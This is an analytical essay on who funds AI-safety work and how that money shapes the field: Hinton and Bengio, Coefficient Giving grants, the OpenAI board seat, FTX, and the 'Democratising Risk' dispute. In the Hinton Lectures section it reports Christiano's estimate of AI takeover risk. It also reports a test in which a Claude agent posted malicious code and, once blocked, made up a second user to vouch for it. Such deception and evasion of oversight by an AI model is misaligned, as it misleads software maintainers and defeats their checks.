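Hinton and Bengio are better placed to judge AI risk than many famous signatories. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with LeCun for their work on neural networks, so they know how these systems learn and how often they surprise their builders. They were also warning about the success of their own work, which people seldom do for personal gain. But whether humans lose control of AI depends partly on governments, company security and other matters outside a computer scientist's training. LeCun also thinks the extinction warnings are wrong,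 so anyone who accepts them because Hinton and Bengio do needs a reason to discount his view.

A survey gives better evidence of what specialists think than an open letter does, because it also includes people who disagree. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. At least half put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of control at 5% or more. Only about one in seven of those invited replied, but the results are still easier to interpret than a list of people who chose to sign a letter. They suggest that Hinton and Bengio are more worried than most of their colleagues, though others share their concern.

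The organisers have a good defence. The Center for AI Safety said it kept its one-sentence statement so short because experts found it hard to voice concern about the worst risks, and it wanted to show how many shared that concern. A list of names is the right evidence for that, and a long argument would have been worse because every added paragraph gives someone a reason not to sign. The arguments are available elsewhere. The 2015 signatories endorsed a research agenda, the Center for AI Safety published a long paper on catastrophic risks a few weeks after its statement, and Bengio, Hinton and 23 others set out their case in the journal Science in 2024.

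These papers reached far fewer people than the letters did. A newspaper reader in May 2023 learned that eminent people feared extinction, but usually learned little about how it might happen. The signatories may have had different mechanisms in mind, such as engineered diseases or machines that resist being switched off. Much of the news coverage therefore offered famous names in place of arguments, though the research literature did not. Readers learned from the names that the question was respectable, which many had doubted, but had to look elsewhere to find out whether the signatories were right.

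Opponents of regulation also think famous names matter. According to Fortune (2025), a new pro-AI super PAC (a US political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections) aimed partly to counter the case for regulation made by Hinton and other well-known researchers.

### Hinton leaves Google

Hinton did not sign the pause letter. He told The New York Times, which reported his resignation on 1 May 2023, that he had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had left his job, and that Google had acted responsibly. This is a rare admission of self-censorship, and his salary came from an AI company rather than a charitable donor. Four weeks after the report, he signed the extinction statement.

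When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, he gave up a salary and his access to unreleased work. The sacrifice was smaller than some headlines implied. He was 75 and said his age was one reason for leaving, and he had been wealthy since 2013, when Google paid $44 million for the company he had formed with two students. Leaving let him say what he liked and gained him an audience. Millions of people have since heard him on television and podcasts, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, which he won for much earlier research, made him better known.

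In January 2026 Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave US$700,000 for Hinton's public work on AI safety, according to the University of Toronto's *What happens when AI is smarter than us?* (2026). The gift lets him be selective about which events he attends. It cannot explain why he resigned nearly three years earlier, and he had been warning people throughout that time without it, but it may well help him reach more of them now. His Toronto colleague Roger Grosse, who also works for Anthropic, said that Hinton's standing makes it "harder for skeptics to dismiss the risks as just speculation".

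Bengio stayed at his university in Montreal and became one of the most active campaigners for AI regulation. In 2025 he started LawZero, a nonprofit that tries to design safer AI, with about $30 million from donors including FLI and Tallinn. He too had been warning about AI's risks before LawZero received this money.

### The Hinton Lectures

Hinton also lends his name to an annual lecture series in Toronto. Three organisations presented the November 2026 lectures: the insurer Manulife, the Global Risk Institute, which studies risk for the financial industry, and the AI Safety Foundation, a charity that Hinton co-founded. TELUS, a telephone company, sponsored an evening. The AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* names these backers but doesn't say how much they gave. None of them is a large AI safety donor or a developer of the most advanced AI. Three of the four panellists who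 joined the lecturer on the first two nights worked for Manulife, TELUS or the Global Risk Institute.

The choice of lecturer seems to matter more. Hinton nominates speakers with Grosse, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, and Beth Barnes, who runs METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Jacob Steinhardt gave the first series in 2024, according to the Global Risk Institute's *AI RISING*, Owain Evans gave the second, and Paul Christiano gave the third. All three study how to keep AI systems under control, and no one who thinks the danger is small has yet given a series in Toronto. All three were also at Asilomar in 2017, and Evans and Christiano led projects that won grants in FLI's 2015 round. Those grants helped support people who were addressing a large public a decade later, though Open Philanthropy thought even then that some of the projects would have found money elsewhere.

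Christiano is not a celebrity, but few people know the subject better. At OpenAI he helped develop the method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and he now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He told the audience that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems would be pursuing their own goals and people who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as one person trying to stop the US military. Wells quotes him in *Driverless* (2026) as calling this "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. Hinton said that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knew how to control it.

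A few days later, Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk of an AI takeover over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). He asked developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect those algorithms from theft, and admitted that few people shared this view. He said he was speaking as a private citizen. He helps govern OpenAI's foundation, and his warning has no obvious benefit for the company.

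Over three evenings, Christiano had time to give reasons, and reporters passed on several of them. He argued that AI had produced more mathematics in October than in the previous decade, and that AI research is enough like mathematics that the same could happen there. He also described a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which a Claude agent had posted malicious code. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that when the software's maintainers blocked the agent, it made up a second user to vouch for it.

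The headlines differed widely. BetaKit, a Canadian technology site, used *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). Wells wrote beneath his title that AI "will probably kill most of us". Christiano had given even odds of a takeover in the fastest case and called it reasonably likely that many people would then die, so the combined probability is less than one half. He did say that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room, but the most likely of many causes can still be improbable.

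## Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, whose foundation paid for Hinton's public work, also pay for most of the AI safety field. They give largely on the advice of Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which began in 2011 as GiveWell Labs. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reports that the organization has given away about $7 billion, mostly the couple's money, and is a large donor to global health and animal welfare. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger (2026), reported in his annual letter that it gave over $1 billion in 2025, including more than $200 million from other donors.

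AI risk was at first a small addition to the foundation's grantmaking. By October 2016 the foundation had given about $7.5 million to work on the subject, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Most of that, $5.5 million, went to a new centre at Berkeley led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

### Reasons for choosing AI

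Holden Karnofsky, who had turned down Yudkowsky's institute in 2012, announced in 2016 that AI would be a major priority for Open Philanthropy. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors* partly credits FLI with persuading him. If that is right, FLI's early work helped bring in the field's largest donor as well as Musk.

Open Philanthropy judges a cause by its importance, how few others work on it and whether money can help. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky put the chance of "transformative" AI within twenty years at 10% or more. He defined this as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He expected most of the effects to be good, but wanted to work on the dangers of misuse, for instance by terrorists or an authoritarian government, and of accidents in which a very capable system pursues a badly specified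 goal. He thought a global catastrophe caused by an accident was fairly unlikely, though perhaps likely enough to matter given the stakes.

The argument multiplies the chance of an outcome by its stakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a housing reform would certainly do one unit of good, while work on AI would do a hundred units, but only if transformative AI arrives within twenty years. If the chance of that is 10%, the AI work is worth ten units on average. Karnofsky had rejected arguments from tiny probabilities in 2012, but that objection does not apply to a probability as large as 10%. The argument's weak point is the figure of a hundred units, because nobody can measure how much good the AI work would do.

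He gave lower priority to lost jobs and inequality because he expected those harms to be gradual and less extreme, and to attract other funders. That decision steered money away from many of the AI ethics field's concerns. It followed from the foundation's stated criteria, and a donor with different criteria could have reached the opposite decision from the same evidence.

Karnofsky also anticipated much of the later criticism. He wrote that if he paid people to discuss misuse, they would "have incentives to attract as much attention as possible", which might lead to harmful regulation too early. He thought reporters had already exaggerated the risks, and he worried that his advisers and the effective altruists around him formed an echo chamber. To check, his staff asked to talk to 35 AI researchers outside their circle and spoke with 25. They met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected,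 but a few prominent researchers they suspected were sceptics declined to talk, so the sample probably leaned towards the foundation's view.

### How a grant is decided

Coefficient Giving finds most of its grantees itself, although it sometimes invites applications. Its *Grantmaking Process* describes the usual steps. An investigator talks to a promising person or group and writes a short note for senior staff. If they agree, the investigator spends one to three months on the case, which takes about twenty hours of the candidate's time. Senior staff then approve or refuse the grant. Formally, they only recommend it to another body, such as Moskovitz and Tuna's Good Ventures foundation, but more than 99.5% of the grants they approve are paid.

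A small number of employees therefore make the real decision. The foundation designed its process to put major weight on the judgement of individual leaders and programme officers, as Karnofsky (2016) explained in *Evolution of my views on potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence*. Under the rules in Coefficient Giving's *Our Grantmaking So Far*, an officer could award up to 10% of their grants with only basic checks.

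In 2026 Coefficient Giving sped up its grantmaking further. A typical AI grant now needs active approval from one person besides the investigator. The foundation approved an initial $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, twelve days after the first conversation. The money is for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

Such a system can fund an unusual project that a committee would have rejected after averaging its members' views. It also depends heavily on whom the investigators know. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* acknowledges that many staff belong to, or have close ties with, the organisations and communities that benefit from the grants. Investigators must list relatives, partners, close friends, mentors and former employers, and update the list at least once a year. The foundation's lawyers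 may then recommend a second reviewer or take the investigator off the case. These rules deal with favours to friends, but they do much less about the influence of spending ten years among people who all think extinction is a serious possibility, which can affect even an investigator with no friends among the grantees.

### Growth and what the money bought

| Period | AI safety grants and commitments |
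|---|---|
| To October 2016, in total | about $7.5 million |
| To 2023, in total | $330 million |
| 2024 | $168 million |
| 2025 | $351 million |
| 2026, expected | over $1 billion |

The last four rows add up to roughly $1.85 billion, more than half of it in 2026. In August 2026 alone the foundation committed $352 million, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. The sum is approximate because the $330 million is Campos and Schiff's figure, and they may have defined the field differently. The foundation's own totals cover technical safety, security and field-building, so they may not include its grants for policy work.

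AI funding has risen sharply without crowding out everything else. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) announces a commitment of similar size from Coefficient Giving for global health. Coefficient Giving described it as a one-off surge, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, and Berger put the foundation's total giving for 2026 at $2 billion. A billion for health, over a billion for AI and more than $150 million for biosecurity add up to more than that, so the AI budget probably grew after he spoke.

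The individual grants vary enormously in size:

| Purpose | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | Resolution, a new organisation under Geoffrey Irving | $160 million |
| Technical research | Redwood Research | over $70 million over two years |
| Data and forecasts | Epoch AI | $68 million over three years |
| Computing for research | Jacob Steinhardt's laboratory at Berkeley | $2.6 million over three years |
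| Policy and strategy | RAND, a research institute | $2.5 million |
| Training | MATS, a research fellowship | $0.7 million |

Resolution's grant is the foundation's largest ever for AI safety. The training grant in the table is far smaller, but it is one of many. The team that brings people into the field gave away more than $150 million in 2025, mostly for work on AI. If nearly all of that is part of the $351 million, field-building received about two-fifths of the budget. The team funds courses, university groups, careers advice, policy fellowships and events such as The Curve, a conference on AI.

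The careers adviser 80,000 Hours estimates that only a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, and over a thousand by 2025. It attributes some of the growth to the rise of language models but much of it to paid field-building. Its best example is BlueDot Impact, a team of seven whose courses have reached over 7,000 people, almost 1,000 of whom now work full time in AI safety. That would be almost the entire field of 2025, so either the field is much larger than a thousand or BlueDot defines such jobs broadly. 80,000 Hours credits BlueDot with only a fraction of these careers. If each course made its student 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot produced about a hundred of them.

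Open Philanthropy's own survey provides better evidence. In 2023 it asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, to name the four most important influences on their careers, without giving them a list to choose from. About 60% named a programme or organisation that the foundation's field-building team was funding. A quarter named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours and 12% named effective altruism conferences. Yudkowsky's writing, which cost donors very little by comparison, was named by 11%.

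The survey is good evidence that these programmes affected who joined. It doesn't show how many would have joined anyway, and it missed everyone who took a course, found the arguments weak and went back to their old job. Respondents also knew that a major funder of their field was running the survey. Even if these problems inflated the results a lot, paid programmes probably account for a good part of the field's current membership. Campos and Schiff mention the criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture", and one would expect that if a quarter of its members joined through similar student groups.

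### A board seat at OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, a laboratory that was building AI. This was four times the total it had given to AI risk by the previous October. According to the foundation's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), it got no shares, but Karnofsky got a seat on OpenAI's board, where he and one other director would oversee safety and governance. He also planned to visit the office about once a week.

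Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI rather than from the research it funded. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within twenty years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than any group that only studied risk. It also gave prominence as a reason for the funding, saying that one benefit it expected from laboratories like OpenAI was "raising the general profile and legitimacy of work to reduce AI risk".

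It also disclosed unusually close personal ties. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, then researchers at OpenAI, advised the foundation on technical questions and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Readers could take these ties into account. But some of the technical advisers the foundation consulted about the grant had an obvious interest in it, and OpenAI's staff reviewed the explanation before the foundation published it.

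Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that Open Philanthropy's $30 million was too small a sum to matter to OpenAI, so OpenAI must have wanted something else. He thought it wanted the approval of a respected AI safety funder, and that the two organisations were exchanging validation. This was a sensible reading when OpenAI had announced $1 billion in commitments. It looks weaker now that OpenAI has put its total donations at a little over $130 million, because Open Philanthropy's share was nearly a quarter of that and not far short of Musk's $38 million.

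The same correction also supports critics who say the grant sped up AI. Training new kinds of model is unpredictable, and a laboratory with more money can run more experiments before it has to show investors a success. Two years of extra funding might have let OpenAI reach the results that persuaded Microsoft to invest $1 billion in 2019. Defenders of the grant answer that OpenAI already existed, had other wealthy backers who could have given more, and would most likely have gone to investors sooner without the grant. If so, refusing the grant might have made OpenAI sooner into the commercial company that the critics dislike. Neither account is proven, but the defenders' seems somewhat more likely to me, because rich people were keen to fund OpenAI in those years.

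The events of 2023 give outsiders more evidence of whether the seat bought influence for safety than Karnofsky's tenure does. Directors owe their organisation confidentiality, so outsiders know little about what Karnofsky achieved before he left in 2021. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed Sam Altman. She later denied that a technical advance had frightened them. Fortune (2024) reported that she told an interviewer Altman had for years withheld information the board needed. OpenAI's staff threatened a mass resignation, Altman returned within days, and only one of the four directors kept a seat.

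The directors had the legal power to remove Altman but could not keep him out when employees were ready to quit. By the end of 2023, the investment in board seats had largely failed as a way to govern OpenAI. Coefficient Giving now generally discourages its staff from joining grantees' boards and suggests that they attend meetings as observers or send comments instead.

### The collapse of FTX

For most of 2022 the field seemed about to gain a second donor on the same scale. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was a well-known effective altruist, and in February his foundation launched the Future Fund to improve humanity's long-term prospects. The Future Fund planned to give away at least $100 million that year and said it could in principle give $1 billion. Its interests included safe AI, preventing engineered pandemics and improving institutions.

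The FTX Future Fund wanted to spend quickly and see what worked. In its first public update, the Future Fund (2022) described an open call for applications and a "regranting" programme, which gave other people budgets to distribute at their discretion. It also offered large prizes to anyone who could change its mind about AI. Fortune (2022) reported $160 million in awards by 1 September. EA Forum's *Future Fund* puts the fund's grants at around $100 million. The difference may be money the fund had promised but not yet paid.

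FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The Future Fund's staff resigned that week and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its promises. The collapse also affected grantees outside AI. HelixNano, a start-up working on a Covid vaccine, had won $10 million. ProPublica, the investigative news organisation, had a grant from a related foundation and learned that the payments due in 2023 and 2024 were on hold.

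Some AI safety groups had to worry about money they had already received, because a bankrupt company's creditors can try to recover it. The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano had founded, said it would return $1.25 million. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed 80,000 Hours, agreed to return about $27 million. FTX's lawyers also looked into $6.5 million that the Center for AI Safety received in 2022.

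The collapse of FTX was what economists call a natural experiment, in which something removes one possible cause for reasons unrelated to the outcome and researchers can watch what happens next. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, failed because of fraud, which had nothing to do with public interest in AI. If attention simply followed money, extinction risk should have received little attention in 2023.

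AI risk got more public attention in 2023 than in any earlier year, with the pause letter, Hinton's resignation from Google, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit. Effective altruism was in disgrace, and its most famous donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, was awaiting trial for most of the year. Attention to AI risk grew quickly just after much of the new donor money vanished, which suggests that it doesn't need a steady supply of such money.

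The experiment has a serious flaw, however, because OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, nineteen days after the bankruptcy. This makes the effect of losing the money hard to separate from the effect of the new technology. Without ChatGPT, attention to AI risk might have fallen in 2023, and the loss of FTX funding might have been part of the reason.

Earlier spending also makes the result harder to interpret, because the skills and contacts a grant pays for outlast it. The Center for AI Safety organised the extinction statement six months after FTX collapsed, but it had already received $6.5 million from FTX and about $5 million from Open Philanthropy. That money probably helped put the group in a position to approach Altman and Hassabis. The field's main donor, Open Philanthropy, also survived the collapse. By 2023 it had granted at least twice as much for AI as the Future Fund had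 awarded across all its causes.

A more exact test would compare Future Fund grantees who had received their money before November with those who were still waiting for it. Many were in one group rather than the other only because of chance timing, so any later difference in how often reporters and other researchers cited their work would be some evidence of a grant's effect. ChatGPT affected both groups equally, so it would explain little of the difference.

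A crash in AI shares would be a much worse experiment, because it would make donors poorer and the public less interested in AI at the same time, and no one could tell the two effects apart. In 2026 Chen asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose 80% of their value within two years, and one commenter relayed an estimate of 10%.

### Adding up the field's money

Critics of the AI safety field have published much larger funding totals than its funders have. The best known come from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology and culture who has spent years mapping the organisations that warn about AI. In a post saved in the bookmark collection *Test Information Space*, she noted that two summaries, of $500 million and $883 million, had left out the $665 million that went to FLI. She raised the totals to about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion.

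The omission was fair to correct, but $665 million is the wrong figure to use here because the Future of Life Institute seems to have got only about $396 million from Vitalik Buterin's coins, and the rest never funded anything.

In October 2026 Weiss-Blatt published a map with a total of $2.879 billion, which combines past grants, transfers between organisations and projections. Adding transfers to grants can count the same dollar twice. For example, Buterin gave FLI $665.8 million, and FLI passed $372.7 million on to other charities in 2022. Adding the two amounts would give more than $1 billion from Buterin's gift alone.

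Projections can overstate funding, because the money may never be paid. A funding map drawn in the spring of 2022 could have shown $1 billion from the Future Fund for that year, but the fund paid out at most 16% of that.

Weiss-Blatt's total of $2.879 billion is still a reasonable guess at what donors will have committed by the end of 2026, though it is more than double what they had committed by the end of 2025. Coefficient Giving had committed about $850 million by then. If it supplied 70% of the field's money throughout, as it did in 2025, all donors together had committed about $1.2 billion. If the foundation commits the expected $1 billion in 2026 and other donors again supply 30% of the money, the total will reach roughly $2.6 billion.

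The Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, reached a far higher figure. According to a New York Post article quoted in *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, the group found that a network of donors around Coefficient Giving had spent $5.9 billion and publicly pledged another $37.8 billion. According to the same article, $611 million went to election candidates, political groups and AI safety organisations, about a tenth of the $5.9 billion.

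Coefficient Giving's AI programme, including everything it expects to commit in 2026, would make up less than a third of the $5.9 billion. The other AI safety donors are much smaller. Most of the total must therefore be something other than AI safety grants, and may well include spending on causes such as mosquito nets. The $37.8 billion consists of pledges, whose value can change a great deal before anyone spends the money.

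*The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* also points out that the Bull Moose Project shares an address and financial connections with a conservative institute close to President Trump. In its story, the Post quoted the head of Build American AI without mentioning who funds the group, which belongs to a super PAC whose donors include a co-founder of OpenAI. These connections are a reason to check the arithmetic, though they don't make it wrong.

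Funding for AI ethics is harder to add up because the foundations that provide it also fund work on labour, civil rights and democracy, and one grant may serve several of these causes. In October 2025 ten American foundations, including MacArthur and Ford, announced a joint programme called Humanity AI and promised $500 million over five years. That averages $100 million a year, compared with $351 million from Coefficient Giving alone in 2025.

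Both sums are tiny compared with the money spent on building AI. According to Stanford University, private investors put about $109 billion into American AI companies in 2024, roughly 650 times what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety that year. Most of this money pays for computers and engineers, and very little for persuading anyone, so the comparison is not quite fair. But companies also affect what the public thinks about AI when they advertise products and release them to hundreds of millions of people.

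### Sacks's charge

In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, drew on Weiss-Blatt's research to accuse donors of manufacturing the public's distrust of AI. He called them the "Doomer Industrial Complex" and said they had spent $1 billion on propaganda. His evidence was a survey in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The Fortune reporter Eva Roytburg described the accusation and collected replies to it in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (2025).

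Open Philanthropy's spokesperson told her that technology had drastically improved human lives, and that AI could speed up science and economic growth but also posed "some unprecedented risks". The spokesperson added that leaders across the political spectrum shared that view. The reply is consistent with what Karnofsky wrote in 2016, but it doesn't address the main point of the accusation, which was that the foundation's grants had changed public opinion.

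Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, gave a partial answer to the claim that donors had manufactured public distrust of AI. He said that most people who fear AI worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which the billionaires don't talk about. If donors had manufactured the distrust, the public would probably repeat the donors' concerns. He also described the hundreds of groups on Weiss-Blatt's map as more fragmented and less sinister than she and Sacks suggested. Weiss-Blatt regards them as a movement organised from the top down.

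She has a point about the structure. One foundation supplied about 70% of the money in 2025. Campos and Schiff, who are far more sympathetic to the field, also describe it as an elite project with no mass movement behind it. Groups with the same funder can sound alike because of how they were selected, without anybody coordinating them.

Sacks's survey does little to support the rest of the charge. China and the United States differ in their press, politics and recent economic growth, as well as in how much AI safety donors spend there. The same survey, by the polling company Ipsos, put Canada at 40% and the Netherlands at 36%, although Coefficient Giving has concentrated its policy work on Washington. The American figure had also risen by four percentage points since 2022, while the foundation's spending on AI was growing quickly. Sacks could reply that donors may have slowed the American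 increase, since the figure rose by eight points in Canada and Britain, but that would be a much smaller effect than creating the country's distrust.

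## The "Democratising Risk" dispute: can critics speak when few donors pay?

When one foundation supplies most of a field's money, the people who work in that field have the most to lose by disagreeing with the foundation. At the end of 2021, two existential risk researchers, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, published a long criticism of their field. Cremer worked at Nick Bostrom's institute in Oxford, which had received over $14 million from Open Philanthropy. Kemp worked at a similar centre in Cambridge that Jaan Tallinn had co-founded.

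*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) agrees that human extinction deserves serious study but objects to what it calls the techno-utopian approach of the field's best-known writers. This approach combines transhumanism (the view that people could become something better through technology), total utilitarianism (the view that more happy lives are always better, whoever lives them) and strong longtermism (the view that effects on the far future should often decide what we do now). Few people hold all three beliefs, yet the field's definitions depend on them. Under Bostrom's original definition, a world in which people live fairly and sustainably for a billion years without much new technology is an existential catastrophe, as extinction is. Cremer and Kemp wanted researchers to study the causes of extinction separately from the question of which futures are best.

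Cremer and Kemp also thought the field's way of assessing risk was out of date. Climate scientists ask what the hazard is, who is exposed to it, how vulnerable they are and what harm the response might do, whereas writers on existential risk mostly list hazards and ask whether each could kill everyone. They warned that a field looking for one such hazard "will end up writing science fiction", and thought AI ranked so high partly because nobody could yet rule out the stories about it.

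Third, Cremer and Kemp criticised the use of expected value, which multiplies stakes by probability and which also lay behind Open Philanthropy's choice of AI. If there is a 1% chance that 10⁵⁴ people will one day exist, the expected number is 10⁵². Lowering the chance of extinction by one in 10²⁰, too little for anyone to measure, is then worth 10³² lives, far more than the number of people alive today. Cremer and Kemp argued that nobody knows such probabilities well enough to multiply them, and suggested setting aside risks below some threshold of plausibility.

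John Halstead, whose work on climate change *Democratising Risk* had criticised, replied under Cremer's forum post of the same name. He said that ignoring probabilities below a threshold has odd results too. In most American states one vote has less than one chance in ten million of deciding a presidential election, so a strict threshold could imply that voting is not worthwhile. This is a real difficulty, but it matters less for AI, because Karnofsky's case for working on it did not rest on tiny probabilities.

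Cremer and Kemp also complained that the field rarely asked how to stop dangerous technology, but one forum reader said he had regularly seen proposals to stop or regulate AI. Fifteen months later the Future of Life Institute called for a pause, so at least one rich institute in the field was willing to propose the kind of measure Cremer and Kemp said the field neglected.

### The warnings about funding

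Cremer described "Democratising Risk" as the most emotionally draining paper she and Kemp had written. More than 20 people reviewed it, about half of them chosen as likely sceptics, and the published text was version 28. Many reviewers were helpful. Others, often senior scholars, told Cremer and Kemp privately that criticising central figures in effective altruism could lose them and their institutions funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy. According to Cremer, some of these reviewers tried to prevent publication.

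This is first-hand testimony that people gave such warnings, but it doesn't show that the warnings were correct. Cremer protected the privacy of the people involved and published no messages, so outsiders cannot check what they said. She didn't report that any funder had refused or withdrawn a grant because of the paper, and wrote that she and Kemp didn't know whether the fears were warranted. She later added that the senior scholars had given no convincing reasons for their fears, and that her own experience with Open Philanthropy's staff suggested the opposite.

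Funders answered quickly. William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, said he was sorry and offered to help fund similar criticism. One grantmaker wrote that the paper would not count against its authors in any decision he made. Another said that whoever had warned the authors "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". The head of EA Funds, a smaller funder, was interested in funding critiques.

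Aaron Gertler, who was about to join Open Philanthropy, thought the scholars' fears were unwarranted. He couldn't find Kemp's centre in the foundation's grants database, and argued that the foundation "can't cut funding it doesn't provide". This argument doesn't apply to Tallinn, or to Cremer's institute, which did have Open Philanthropy grants. But Gertler found it inconceivable that the foundation would stop supporting dozens of researchers in Oxford over a single paper.

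I think Cremer's reply to him was the best point in the exchange. Open Philanthropy might behave well while researchers lower in the hierarchy, who influence junior colleagues' jobs, act as though it would not. A junior researcher can then lose a post even though no funder made a threat.

Some of the hostility had nothing to do with money. A reader who signed as Rubi complained that Cremer and Kemp often asserted a claim, cited a paper or two and skipped the obvious reply. They answered that they were listing a field's open questions and could not settle each one. Other readers thought "Democratising Risk" was unfair to Bostrom, who had discussed worldwide surveillance as a remedy only if technology turned out to make civilisation's ruin very likely. Cremer pointed out that Bostrom had published the idea in a policy journal and promoted it in a TED talk.

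It later emerged that Emile Torres, by then one of effective altruism's fiercest opponents, had worked on an early draft. Cremer said that she and Kemp had parted from Torres and written a different paper, and that the people in her account had not known about the collaboration. If she is right, dislike of Torres does not explain the warnings. But reviewers may advise against publishing a paper because they think it is weak, because they fear a funder's reaction, or both, and it is hard to tell which from the advice.

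Cremer reported that effective altruists had been kind to her after publication. Her later essay in Vox, *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), was harsher and described existential risk research as "funded, populated, and driven by EAs". A forum reader was upset by the essay's quotations from people who had told Cremer they couldn't voice their doubts openly.

### Why silence is hard to count

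A researcher may hold back a criticism even if she thinks retaliation is unlikely. Suppose she sees a 5% chance that a critical paper will cost her a grant worth three years' salary. Her expected loss is about eight weeks' pay, which is more than most papers are worth to their author. If she drops the paper, neither she nor her colleagues learn how the funder would have reacted, so the fear can last for years without anyone being punished. So if nobody can name a critic who was punished, funders may tolerate criticism, or researchers may be too afraid to publish it.

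In January 2023 an anonymous critique, *It's been a rough few months, hasn't it?*, said that many effective altruists would agree with much of it but had kept quiet to protect their careers and their chances of "ever getting funded again". *EA is very open to some kinds of critique* blames the funding structure, in which a few closely connected funders pay for most of the work. When readers asked for examples of suppressed criticism, the anonymous writers replied that there were few because the critics had never published. That could well be true, but they could give the same answer if no criticism had been suppressed.

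A commenter on *The number of burner accounts is too damn high* doubted the reasons people gave for posting anonymously. The commenter argued that people who fear only funny looks will claim to fear for their jobs, because that earns sympathy while the real reason seems cowardly. The commenter also thought that effective altruist institutions punish dissent about as much as other white-collar employers do, and usually over something more serious than a forum post. Gertler, who had spent three years at the Centre for Effective Altruism, said he had searched at length for a clear case of retaliation and had not yet found one.

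Social scientists have a partial solution, called a list experiment. Half the respondents see four harmless statements and report only how many are true of them. The rest see the same four plus "I have withheld a criticism because of a funder". If the first group averages 1.8 and the second 2.1, about 30% have withheld a criticism for this reason, and no individual has had to admit it. A few hundred replies would give a rough estimate, which the forum arguments have not produced.

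Deference to funders is easier to observe because it shows up in decisions. *On deference to funders* describes an organisation that changed its whole strategy after about three sentences of feedback, without first talking to the funder. Oliver Habryka, who runs the company behind LessWrong, said that Dustin Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation around 2023 (TimothyTelleenLawton, 2025, *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*). Habryka claimed that a project then had to be obviously safe for Moskovitz's reputation before Open Philanthropy could fund it. His company had relied on the foundation's grants, so he knows the subject well but is hardly neutral. If he is right, the pressure worked against projects that could embarrass Moskovitz, and may have made the field's public statements more cautious.

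The clearest account of pressure to stay silent comes from a company, OpenAI. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a former employee said an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff reviewed research papers. Most comments from outside the research team were about appearances, and researchers avoided projects they did not expect to get cleared. A former researcher there said claims about how good AI would be faced a much lower bar than claims about its downsides. Self-censorship at OpenAI therefore probably made warnings less prominent.

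### Ahmed and colleagues on a shared culture

People can also come to agree without fearing anyone. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton, studies how this happens in the AI safety field. An epistemic culture is a group's shared habits for deciding what counts as knowledge. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the study as an ethnography of forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, also lists career advice and research among the areas examined.

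They illustrate the first site with an imagined computer science student. She joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job at an AI company to reduce risk. In her spare time she reads safety papers posted on the same forums. She uses her own judgement at each step, but chooses among options the same community has put in front of her.

Forecasting turns the community's beliefs into numbers, which spread easily. Cremer and Kemp give the example of the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe within a century. Reporters repeatedly presented this as the chance of extinction, although it also covers permanent collapse and dystopia. Safety research can strengthen shared views when researchers write mainly for readers who already accept their assumptions. Prize competitions bring in outsiders, but the organisers choose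 the question, and entrants who think it is a bad one have little chance of winning.

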